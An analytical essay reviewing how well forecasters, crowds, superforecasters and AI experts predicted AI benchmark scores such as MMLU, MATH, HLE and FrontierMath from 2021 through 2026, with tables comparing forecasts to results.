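GPT-4 set the MMLU record in March 2023 with 86.4%. Hypermind's median forecast was 72.5%, so GPT-4 got about half as many questions wrong as the forecast implied (13.6% rather than 27.5%). Forecasters had expected the record to rise by 5 points in the year, but it rose by almost 19. Hypermind kept its forecasts open until August 14, a month after Steinhardt had publicly called the median too low, and GPT-4's score was still far outside the final distribution.

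Steinhardt's forecast for MMLU had a median of 82% and a 75th percentile of 89%. GPT-4's score fell at the 66th percentile, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for that exam. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, although their median forecasts were equally accurate, each missing by 3.4 points on one exam and 4.4 on the other. In a wider ranking, he placed both ahead of the groups in a separate 2022 tournament and put Hypermind last.

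On MATH, Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done best, because its distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. That judgment depended partly on the rules. The record of 69.6% came from an OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which a model wrote many solutions to each problem and the most common answer counted as its final answer. The paper also described a better way to choose among the solutions, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt disqualified the higher score because OpenAI had trained the method on data that the rules did not allow. A result near 80% would have been at about the 68th percentile of his forecast and more than 15 points above Hypermind's median.

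Steinhardt had also moved his median forecast for MATH from 71% to 73%, towards the Metaculus crowd's, before publishing it. The original 71% was closer to the actual result. He made no such adjustment to his MMLU forecast, and the crowd's forecast was closer than his.

The Metaculus question page can mislead readers about how well Metaculus did. *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a median of 86.6% beside the result of 86.4%, but that median is later than the July 2022 forecast. It presumably dates from after GPT-4's release, when forecasters only had to judge whether anyone would beat a known score by the end of June.

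### How Steinhardt arrived at 82%

Most forecasts in these contests give only numbers, but Steinhardt also published his reasoning, so readers can check whether his reasons were right as well as his numbers.

He began with the speed of past gains. Among models that had seen only a few solved examples, the record had risen from 43.9% in July 2020 to 67.5% in March 2022, or about 1.2 points a month. On other language benchmarks, scores had often jumped soon after release and then risen more slowly. MMLU seemed to be past its first jump, so he assumed that it would continue at 75% of its earlier speed:

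0.75 × 1.2 × 12 = 10.8 points in a year

Next he looked for strengths that existing models had separately. Chinchilla held the overall record but got only 54.9% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, which are 19 of the 57. Minerva got 75.0% on them when it answered each question many times and the most common answer counted. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain

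(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2%. No such model existed. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, a separate laboratory under the same parent company, and one of them would have had to train a new model. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that someone would. The figure is rough, since it gives every subject equal weight, but it does not depend much on Chinchilla. Starting from PaLM, the model Google had built Minerva on, the same calculation gives 74.7%.

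He thought Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for the following summer was too low, mainly because two existing models could already score higher between them.

He also thought further work on mathematics and science might add about 3 points, half as much as Minerva had. Calculators could help on some subjects, and better prompts for written reasoning on others. He gave a 20% chance that someone would make an important advance in retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant text before answering, and that it would be used on MMLU. He expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, since nobody had a special reason to work on MMLU.

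Finally he allowed for a year in which nothing happened. By his count, six language models had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models appear at random at that average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of none in a year is

e^(−1.7) ≈ 0.18

In that case the record would probably stay between 67.5% and 74.2%.

He started from 74.2%. Adding 5 points for other improvements gave 79.2%. Adding 10.8 points for the slowed-down trend instead gave 85%, and the full trend gave 89%. He leaned towards 83%, then lowered it a little for the chance of an empty year. His final forecast had its 18th percentile at 74%, its 25th at 77%, its median at 82% and its 75th percentile at 89%.

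Steinhardt added a year of slowed-down trend to 74.2%, a score that no model had reached. Adding it to the actual record of 67.5% gives only 78.3%. He may have counted some of the progress twice, since past gains had presumably come in part from combining earlier advances. But the record rose 18.9 points in the year after Chinchilla, more than the 14.4 points that even the full trend implied, so the high starting point made his forecast more accurate by offsetting most of the slowed-down trend's shortfall.

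### Which improvements arrived

A year later Steinhardt compared his list with what had set the record:

| Source of improvement | Expectation in July 2022 | In GPT-4's 86.4% |
|---|---|---|
| General scaling up of language models | Most of the gain | Yes, and probably more than he expected |
| Chinchilla's training method plus Minerva's mathematical data | 65% likely, 6.7 points | Training method yes, amount of mathematical data unknown |
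| Further work on science and mathematics | About 3 points | Unclear |
| Better prompts for written reasoning | Some gain | Not used |
| Retrieval | 20% likely | Not used |
| No new record-setting model | 18% likely | Did not happen |

Steinhardt rated this reasoning "fairly good". The most important prediction, that general progress would raise the score more than any technique aimed at MMLU, was right. But the check is weaker than it looks in the table, because he had to guess what went into GPT-4, including whether its training data had a larger share of mathematics than Chinchilla's.

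He called the prediction about written reasoning a near miss. The techniques were public by June 2023, and people had used them on other benchmarks, but nobody had formally reported GPT-4's MMLU score with them. Google's voting method later raised that score by less than a point, so using the techniques would hardly have changed the forecast's outcome.

The reasoning for MATH was more detailed and contained more mistakes. Steinhardt had listed a better way of choosing among answers as the most promising source of improvement, easily worth 8 points and possibly 25, but he later had to disqualify it. He had also expected about 5 points from fine-tuning on more mathematical text, but OpenAI used only 1.5 billion tokens of it, compared with 26 billion for Google's Minerva.

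His estimate of where the gain on MATH actually came from was:

- 8 points from fine-tuning the model on its own correct, step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2 points from more training data overall
- minus 1 point from less mathematical fine-tuning

These are guesses, and they add up to 18 points, while the record rose by 19. The first item was in a sense a surprise even to OpenAI, which had meant that step only to make the solutions easier to split into parts. Steinhardt took two lessons from the list. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more data too, and he had wrongly assumed that each new model would keep all the advantages of the last.

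### Why Hypermind's forecasts were too low

Steinhardt first suspected that the participants had not tried very hard or did not know enough about AI. They were paid twenty dollars a question, which does not cover much research, and he later remarked that they did not seem especially good at AI questions. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3%, four years early, was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Better pay and more expertise evidently did not prevent the surprise on MATH, but nobody ran the same check for MMLU.

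The site limited how widely forecasters could spread their distributions, which explains part of the misses. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and published his predictions, had asked in his notes on the MMLU question why the maximum standard deviation was so low. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the 2022 result if the site had let him enter a different distribution. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

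A rough calculation shows how much wider the MMLU distribution had to be. Suppose it was a bell curve around 57.1%. For 67.5% to fall exactly at the 95th percentile, the standard deviation would have to be

(67.5 − 57.1) / 1.645 = 6.3 points

Such a curve puts about 30% of its probability below 53.9%, the score the fine-tuned GPT-3 had already reached, even though a record cannot fall. A sensible forecast of a record is lopsided, with a hard floor at the current score and a long tail above it. Metaculus made such shapes easier to enter by letting people combine several curves. But this doesn't explain why Hypermind's median was 14 points too low in 2023, since widening the curve would not have moved the median.

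Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. One participant recalled that Hypermind's site plotted the current record next to the question, and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. The MMLU medians fit this explanation, since they were about 3 and 5 points above the records at the time. The MATH forecasts fit it less well. The crowd's median for June 2023 was almost 14 points above the record, and in 2021 the crowd had expected MATH scores to rise from 6.9% to 52% within four years. Forecasters on Metaculus could also easily look up the current record, so seeing it cannot have been the whole problem.

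The same participant asked whether the 2023 figures included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. If so, these would have lowered the median, but they cannot have dominated it. In 2021 the crowd expected MMLU scores to reach only 68% by June 2024, yet by July 2022 its median for June 2023 was already 72.5%. Many participants must have raised their forecasts, but by too little.

Metaculus had an advantage unrelated to its forecasters' skill. Its questions opened in July 2022, so nobody had an old forecast to update. Before entering a number, forecasters could also read in the question text that the 2022 result had been "significantly outside forecasters' prediction intervals". Hypermind's participants could have drawn the same lesson from their own losses. The Metaculus crowd was probably smaller, with 45 forecasters listed on the question page against Hypermind's 60 to 70, so the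 difference did not come from averaging more opinions.

GPT-4 accounts for much of the 2023 miss. Without it, the record in June 2023 would have been at least 75.2%, the score Flan-PaLM reached in October 2022, a little over two months after the forecasts closed. GPT-4 can therefore account for at most 11 of the 14 points by which Hypermind's median fell short, since Flan-PaLM had already exceeded the median by the rest. More than one model contributed to the 2022 miss. Gopher alone passed the median, and Chinchilla, from the same laboratory, then scored far above it.

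The forecast was still at fault, even if GPT-4 was a one-off. Records move in jumps because companies release models a few times a year, so a forecaster has to allow for both a large jump and none at all. Steinhardt did this explicitly by giving an 18% chance of a year with no jump and a 25% chance of a score above 89%.

A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* suggested another explanation, that forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. If so, progress per dollar may have been no faster than expected, or even slower. This is plausible but hard to test, because the contest recorded no forecasts of spending on particular models.

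The crowd underestimated progress on MMLU and MATH, but it was not pessimistic about AI in general. It overestimated progress on the altered images in 2022, and by 2024 it had overestimated progress on both vision benchmarks. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* compares the 2021 forecasts for June 2024 with the best scores then published. The crowd had expected 83% on Something Something v2 and 81% on CIFAR-10, and the best scores were 77.5% and 73.7%. Developers had meanwhile put their effort into language models, on a scale that few people foresaw in 2021. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the misses on MMLU and MATH would have made the two vision forecasts worse.

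### The questions for 2024 and 2025

No official result for the 2024 and 2025 MMLU questions appears to be public on either site. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was still waiting for a resolution that October. Published scores are enough for an unofficial comparison:

| Exam and date | Hypermind in 2021 | Metaculus in July 2022 | Best published score |
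|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2024 | 68% | 88% | 90.0% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | — | 93% | 92.3% |
| MATH, June 2024 | 32% | 83% | 87.9% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

The two scores for June 2024 come from *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*. For MMLU in 2025, the table gives the score of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024, on the assumption that no eligible model beat it in the following nine months.

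The Metaculus median forecasts for MMLU made two and three years ahead were within about two points of the outcome. The 2021 forecast for June 2024 was 22 points too low, implying that the best model would get 32% of the questions wrong, more than three times the actual share.

The MMLU record for 2024 was Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, obtained by taking a vote among many answers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for using non-standard prompts, which make MMLU scores hard to compare, and gave Google's Gemini announcement as an example. The contest's rules allowed such methods. If they had allowed only one answer per question, the record would probably have been GPT-4o's 88.7%, and the Metaculus median of 88% would have been off by less than a point.

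Scores on MATH depend heavily on whether a model may run code. The 87.9% in June 2024 came from GPT-4 Turbo with additional software. A year earlier, a few weeks after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool for running programs it wrote. Readers of Steinhardt's review argued over whether that score would have counted if it had come in time. One of MATH's creators said it should not, because the competitions ban calculators and a short script can solve some problems by trying every possible answer. Others replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not rule it out.

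A separate question avoids the dispute because a clarification in early 2022 excluded calculators. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters to predict the record at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. That was 43 points above the Hypermind crowd's forecast for six months later and 7 points above the Metaculus median from July 2022, so even the more accurate crowd underestimated progress on MATH beyond the first year. The final forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, but like the late MMLU median, it shows little foresight because most of the rise had already happened.

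The Metaculus crowd's MMLU forecast may have become less accurate with later information. In 2022, its median forecast for 2025 was 93%, which struck Steinhardt because it meant that one model would match specialists in dozens of subjects. He did not know that 93% was also close to the exam's noise ceiling of roughly 93.5%. By March 2025, the crowd's forecast, presumably for that June, had risen to 94.6%, above the ceiling.

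## Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) treated experts and skilled forecasters as separate groups, unlike the Hypermind and Metaculus contests, which mixed people who knew a lot about AI with people who were good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats. The AI experts predicted exam scores better than the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions settled by mid-2025.

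### How the tournament worked

The XPT was mainly about disasters that could kill a large share of humanity. Its 59 questions also covered nearer-term, more ordinary matters, such as the price of hydrogen and the best scores on three AI benchmarks: MMLU, MATH (competition math problems), and QuALITY (multiple-choice reading comprehension on long passages).

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions again before each submitted a new forecast. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Hypermind could expect far less effort for its twenty dollars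 a question.

The organizers paid for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Accuracy is difficult to reward on questions about the year 2100, so for those questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers.

Superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Discussion did bring the superforecasters closer to each other. On the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, the spread of their estimates shrank by 42%, while the spread among AI experts tripled, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Only five AI experts answered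 that question, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

### The forecasts for 2024

In 2023, Steinhardt compared the XPT's forecasts with his own and wrote that the questions on MMLU and MATH asked about 2024 and 2030. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the end of 2024 and 2030 as the dates for another AI question, on how efficiently developers could train image classifiers. The Forecasting Research Institute's later assessment covers questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which has caused some confusion about the deadline for the exams.

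The forecasts themselves make it possible to check. For MATH in 2024, the AI experts' final median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If the upper half of their distribution was shaped like a bell curve, its standard deviation was

(95 − 80) / 1.645 = 9.1 points

Such a curve implies a 19% chance of a score of at least 87.9%, the record in June 2024, and a 5% chance of at least 94.8%, the record that settled Barnett's Metaculus question at the end of that year. The institute later calculated that the experts had given the actual outcome a 21.4% chance, which is much closer to 19% than to 5%. The deadline was therefore very probably the middle of 2024, as in the Hypermind contest.

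The MMLU forecasts also fit this date. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd's median for MMLU in 2024 was 90.2%. Steinhardt estimated that the crowd gave a 50% chance to a result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been about 90%. The AI experts' 95th percentile was somewhat higher, since the crowd gave only a 30% chance to a result above it. Both groups' medians were below the crowd's. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% was still the record in June 2024, so the result was close to the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

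In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Google's Minerva had already scored 50.3% on June 30, 2022. By the final round, it had risen to somewhere between 89% and 95%. Forecasters who had missed Minerva's result had time to hear about it by then, and at least one participant cited the failure of Hypermind's first forecasts as a warning against underestimating progress.

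### What the probabilities measure

The AI comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
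| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For an exam, each percentage is best read as the probability the group gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. A result at a group's median would therefore get 50%. The MMLU result fell at about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 93rd percentile of the superforecasters'. Both groups underestimated the score, but it was well inside the experts' 90% interval and just inside the superforecasters', so even the superforecasters missed by less than Hypermind's participants had.

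A higher percentage does not always mean a more accurate forecast. A forecaster certain that a model would score 100% on MMLU would have given a 100% chance to a score of at least 90%, and would still have been wrong by ten points. The comparison favors the AI experts only because all their percentages were below 50%. They had underestimated progress too, so expecting more of it than the superforecasters did brought them closer to the result.

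### Why the two groups tied overall

The assessment covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute presumably reaches 172 by counting the dates and parts of the original 59 questions separately. Over these 38, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

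The experts lost on climate technology some of what they had gained on AI:

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts on AI and on climate both expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. The two groups of experts were different people, so the AI experts may still have understood their subject better than the superforecasters did. But the same pattern would appear if experts tended to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to be the one that advanced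 quickly.

The groups' scores differed little on many of the other questions, which were about unlikely events, such as attacks with particular weapons, or quantities that change slowly. Anyone who gave the events a low probability and expected the quantities to stay about the same would have scored well.

This also explains why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

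### How the simple rules would have done on MMLU

Metaculus gives 67.5% as the MMLU record on June 30, 2022, near the start of the tournament. Predicting no change would have been a disaster. The trend would have done well, even though "continue the trend" can mean several things. The record had risen by about 12 points a year between September 2020 and March 2022, or 0.50 a year in log-odds, and June 2024 was two and a quarter years later:

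| Rule | Forecast for June 2024 | Error against 90.0% |
|---|---|---|
| No change from June 2022 | 67.5% | 22.5 points too low |
| No change from October 2022, after Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 14.8 points too low |
| Same gain in points per year | 94.5% | 4.5 points too high |
| Same gain in log-odds per year | 86.5% | 3.5 points too low |

A forecaster could thus have come within five points of the result by extending a straight line, though partly by luck. Extending the line for one more year gives an impossible 106.5%. In the summer of 2021, before Gopher, the same method would have predicted very little progress because the record had hardly moved for months.

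On MATH, the trend rule's forecast depends heavily on whether Minerva's result is included, and it is poor either way. The day before Minerva's release, either rule would have predicted a score below 10% for 2024. A straight line from the first results to Minerva's 50.3% passes 100% before June 2024, when the actual record was 87.9%.

The simple rules' good average performance doesn't mean that forecasters should have used them for AI exams. Predicting "no change" works when most things stay the same, but exam scores changed.

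### Whether the AI experts knew better

The obvious explanation for the experts' better forecasts on AI is that they understood AI better. Another, at least for MATH, is that they may have heard about Minerva sooner, as Steinhardt suggested. The model came out just as participants were making their first forecasts, so this could explain the superforecasters' very low first-round numbers. It can't fully explain the final ones, because both groups had months to catch up before submitting them, although some superforecasters may have stayed too close to their first guesses.

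A few people knew much more than the public did. One participant later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the model's release. This person behaved properly, and there is no sign that others used such knowledge. But an insider can have an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill or a better understanding of the technology.

The experts had also chosen to take part. Steinhardt had suspected that most researchers would do worse than Hypermind's crowd. He attributed the experts' better results to selection and effort, reasoning that people who agree to record their forecasts may be better informed than their colleagues and that they think harder when a prize depends on it. The XPT's results are therefore weak evidence of what the average AI researcher expected in 2022.

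It is unclear how much machine learning the experts knew. In an account quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in the field, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant, who was less worried about AI, complained that people in the worried camp mostly had a superficial understanding of machine learning. If both were right, the experts may have done better because they followed AI news closely or expected large effects from AI in general.

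The groups were small, too. By Hadshar's count, nine AI experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive, as defined by four tests that included answering questions across many fields. If about as many forecast the exam scores, the median depended on the one person in the middle, and replacing two or three people might have moved it by several points.

Four results are also a very small sample. By Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such percentages, a well-calibrated group would have about a 13% chance of being surprised as badly as the experts were, and about a 0.8% chance of being surprised as badly as the superforecasters were, if the four outcomes were independent. By this calculation, the experts' forecasts were reasonable and the superforecasters' were clearly too low.

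But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three exams. If the four results were a single surprise, the superforecasters' average of 9.7% would be the more relevant figure, and a surprise of that size happens to good forecasters about one time in ten. The results were neither independent nor a single surprise. The Olympiad result was partly separate, because it came a year after the exam deadline and owed much to newer methods of training models to reason.

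The experts did not forecast everything better than the superforecasters. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, had reportedly already cost $63 million. A commenter who looked up the details found that the experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion, so debate with superforecasters seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question.

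The groups' forecasts for 2030 also differed little or not at all on the three benchmarks, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*. This may be because any optimistic forecast for a date that far off has to be close to 100%. The similarity suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how soon models would do well on these exams, and much less about whether they would.

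At most, the evidence shows that this group of AI experts forecast exam scores for 2024 better than this group of superforecasters. The experts did better on all four AI outcomes, so their advantage was probably not an accident of one question. It is still unclear whether it came from technical knowledge, more recent news or a general expectation of fast progress.

### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

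The two groups disagreed much more about disasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The groups disagreed most about AI.

Short-run accuracy did not help to show whose long-run estimates deserved more trust, although the organizers had hoped it would. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant.

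A real link could have gone undetected because only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI. A score based on so few questions is a noisy measure of skill, which pushes any correlation towards zero. But there is also good reason to expect a weak link. Someone can be right that exam scores will rise quickly and wrong about whether powerful AI will be dangerous, because the danger depends on what such systems will do and how well people can control them.

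Convincing the superforecasters that AI was progressing faster would have closed only part of the gap between their estimates of extinction risk and those of the AI experts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. When the organizers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%, still below the 3% that the AI experts gave without that assumption.

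The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

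## Forecasts of harder tests in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of MMLU scores had been too low, but public forecasts of HLE scores for the end of 2025 were too high. Among forecasts for newer tests in mathematics, programming and computer use, some were too high and others too low. The size of several apparent misses depends on whether models may use tools or on which version of a test counts.

### Humanity's Last Exam

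In March 2025, Metaculus opened a question on the best HLE score before 2026, *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025). In August the median forecast was 64.6%, with quartiles at 50.6% and 75.1%, from only 14 forecasters. The best score without tools was then 34.8%, so the median implied a rise of about 30 points in under five months.

Progress was much slower than forecast. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools by Google's measurement, 38.3% on the organizers' leaderboard, and 45.8% with tools. All three scores are below the lower quartile.

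With 24 forecasters, the crowd's median was 55.4% at one point and 49.3% at another. With 60, Metaculus showed a median of 50.1% and quartiles of 39% and 61.1%. The accuracy of the larger crowd's forecast depends on whether scores achieved with tools count. The 45.8% score with tools is about 4 points below the median and well within the quartiles, while the 38.3% score without tools is almost 12 points below the median and just under the lower quartile. No official result appears to be public.

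Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, made a similar mistake. At one point, Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?* showed an expected score of 53.8%, with a 93% chance of a score above 25% and a 55% chance of one above 50%. Its rules allowed Scale AI's leaderboard "or other credible sources", so a developer's own figure might have counted. Another market, *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, had stricter rules, which allowed other sources only if Scale AI did not keep its leaderboard up to date.

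The exam's organizers also expected fast progress, and wrote in their 2025 paper that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year, because scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly risen from very low to very high. No model exceeded 50% without tools until April 2026. Nobody can score the organizers' statement as a forecast, however, because "plausibly" is not a probability.

Forecasters had been too optimistic about an exam before. In 2022 Eli Lifland, who took part in Hypermind's contest, wrote a Metaculus question on the hardest part of QuALITY, the reading test that was also in the XPT. The final community forecast for *Question answering on long texts by 2025* was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. Language models improved greatly over those three years, so the result may be low because developers had stopped reporting this score.

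There are fewer forecasts for GPQA Diamond. A Metaculus question about its best score in several future years had a forecast of 93.2%. The record passed that in March 2026 and is now 96.0%, a difference of fewer than six questions.

### Open questions about HLE in 2026

Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) avoids most disputes by using a single source, the top HLE score shown on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day. The question opened on February 6, when the top score was still Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3%. A day later, the crowd gave a 34% chance to a score from 50% up to 55%, 45% to a score from 55% up to 65%, 21% to a score from 65% up to 75%, and no chance to anything lower or higher. These figures probably come from very few people, because a day earlier each of the seven options was at exactly one seventh.

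If probability is spread evenly within each range, the median is 55 + 10 × (16/45), or about 58.6%. In early December, the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 54.8%. If the dashboard still shows that score on December 18, the result will fall in the lowest of the three ranges, five questions short of the next one. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview without tools, 56.8%, would fall in the middle range, and Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% with tools would fall in the highest. Each of the three answers the crowd gave any chance would therefore be correct under some reasonable rule.

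Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, has a market on whether any model will reach 60% on HLE before the end of 2026, according to HLE's website. Octagon AI, which publishes analyses of such markets, reported a price that implied a chance of about 87%, although traders had exchanged only 350 contracts. Good Judgment Open's first-day forecast implied about 44% for the same threshold. A model using tools passed 60% in April, but the best score on the leaderboard would still have to rise by more than 5 points in less than four weeks.

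### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking its readers to forecast the results of five technical tests a year later. None of the tests is a broad exam, but they show whether forecasters were still too cautious about AI in general. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, published the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

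| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
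| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that a model is given at the start and a score of 1 matches the work of human experts, so scores are not percentages.

The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

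Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made higher forecasts on the tests than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected a longer wait did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Similar accuracy is plausible because people may have different reasons to expect a long wait for machines that can replace workers. Some may expect test scores to rise slowly, while others may expect them to rise quickly but think the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

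OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the highest known FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. The starting scores also came from a different source than the results. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while the best score that Epoch AI recorded for o3 was 18.7%.

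Epoch AI suggests two reasons why respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. Some did not extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents forecast scores near 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once a test is half solved. By the end of the year, models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once, but no single model had come close to that share.

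On average, 81% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, so they were almost perfectly calibrated. The evidence is weaker than the number of respondents suggests, because fewer than half gave a usable range and there were only five results. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, just 58% of the ranges contained the result of $30.4 billion a year, which was nearly double the median forecast of $16 billion. Even people who expected unusually fast progress, and were right about the tests, underestimated this revenue.

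### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, started a monthly survey of experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first results. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

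In the first round of questions, in the summer of 2025, participants forecast the best score on FrontierMath at three dates. FrontierMath's main set has several hundred unpublished problems, from advanced undergraduate to specialist level. Each has an answer that a program can check, and mathematicians often need hours or days to find it. The institute told participants that the record was 19%.

| Date | Experts' median | Typical expert's 25th to 75th percentile | Public's median |
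|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% |
| End of 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% |

The result for the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which was higher than most experts expected but just inside a typical expert's middle range. It was above the public's middle range of 20% to 35%. Superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts pointed to how quickly models had mastered earlier tests, including GPQA, and to the recent success of training models to reason. Those with low forecasts thought that the fastest gains were over, or that there was too little good mathematical text to train on. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, saying that it takes creativity that does not come from patterns in language. According to Todd (whose review is discussed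 below), AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The median LEAP expert had given a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027.

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports their median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

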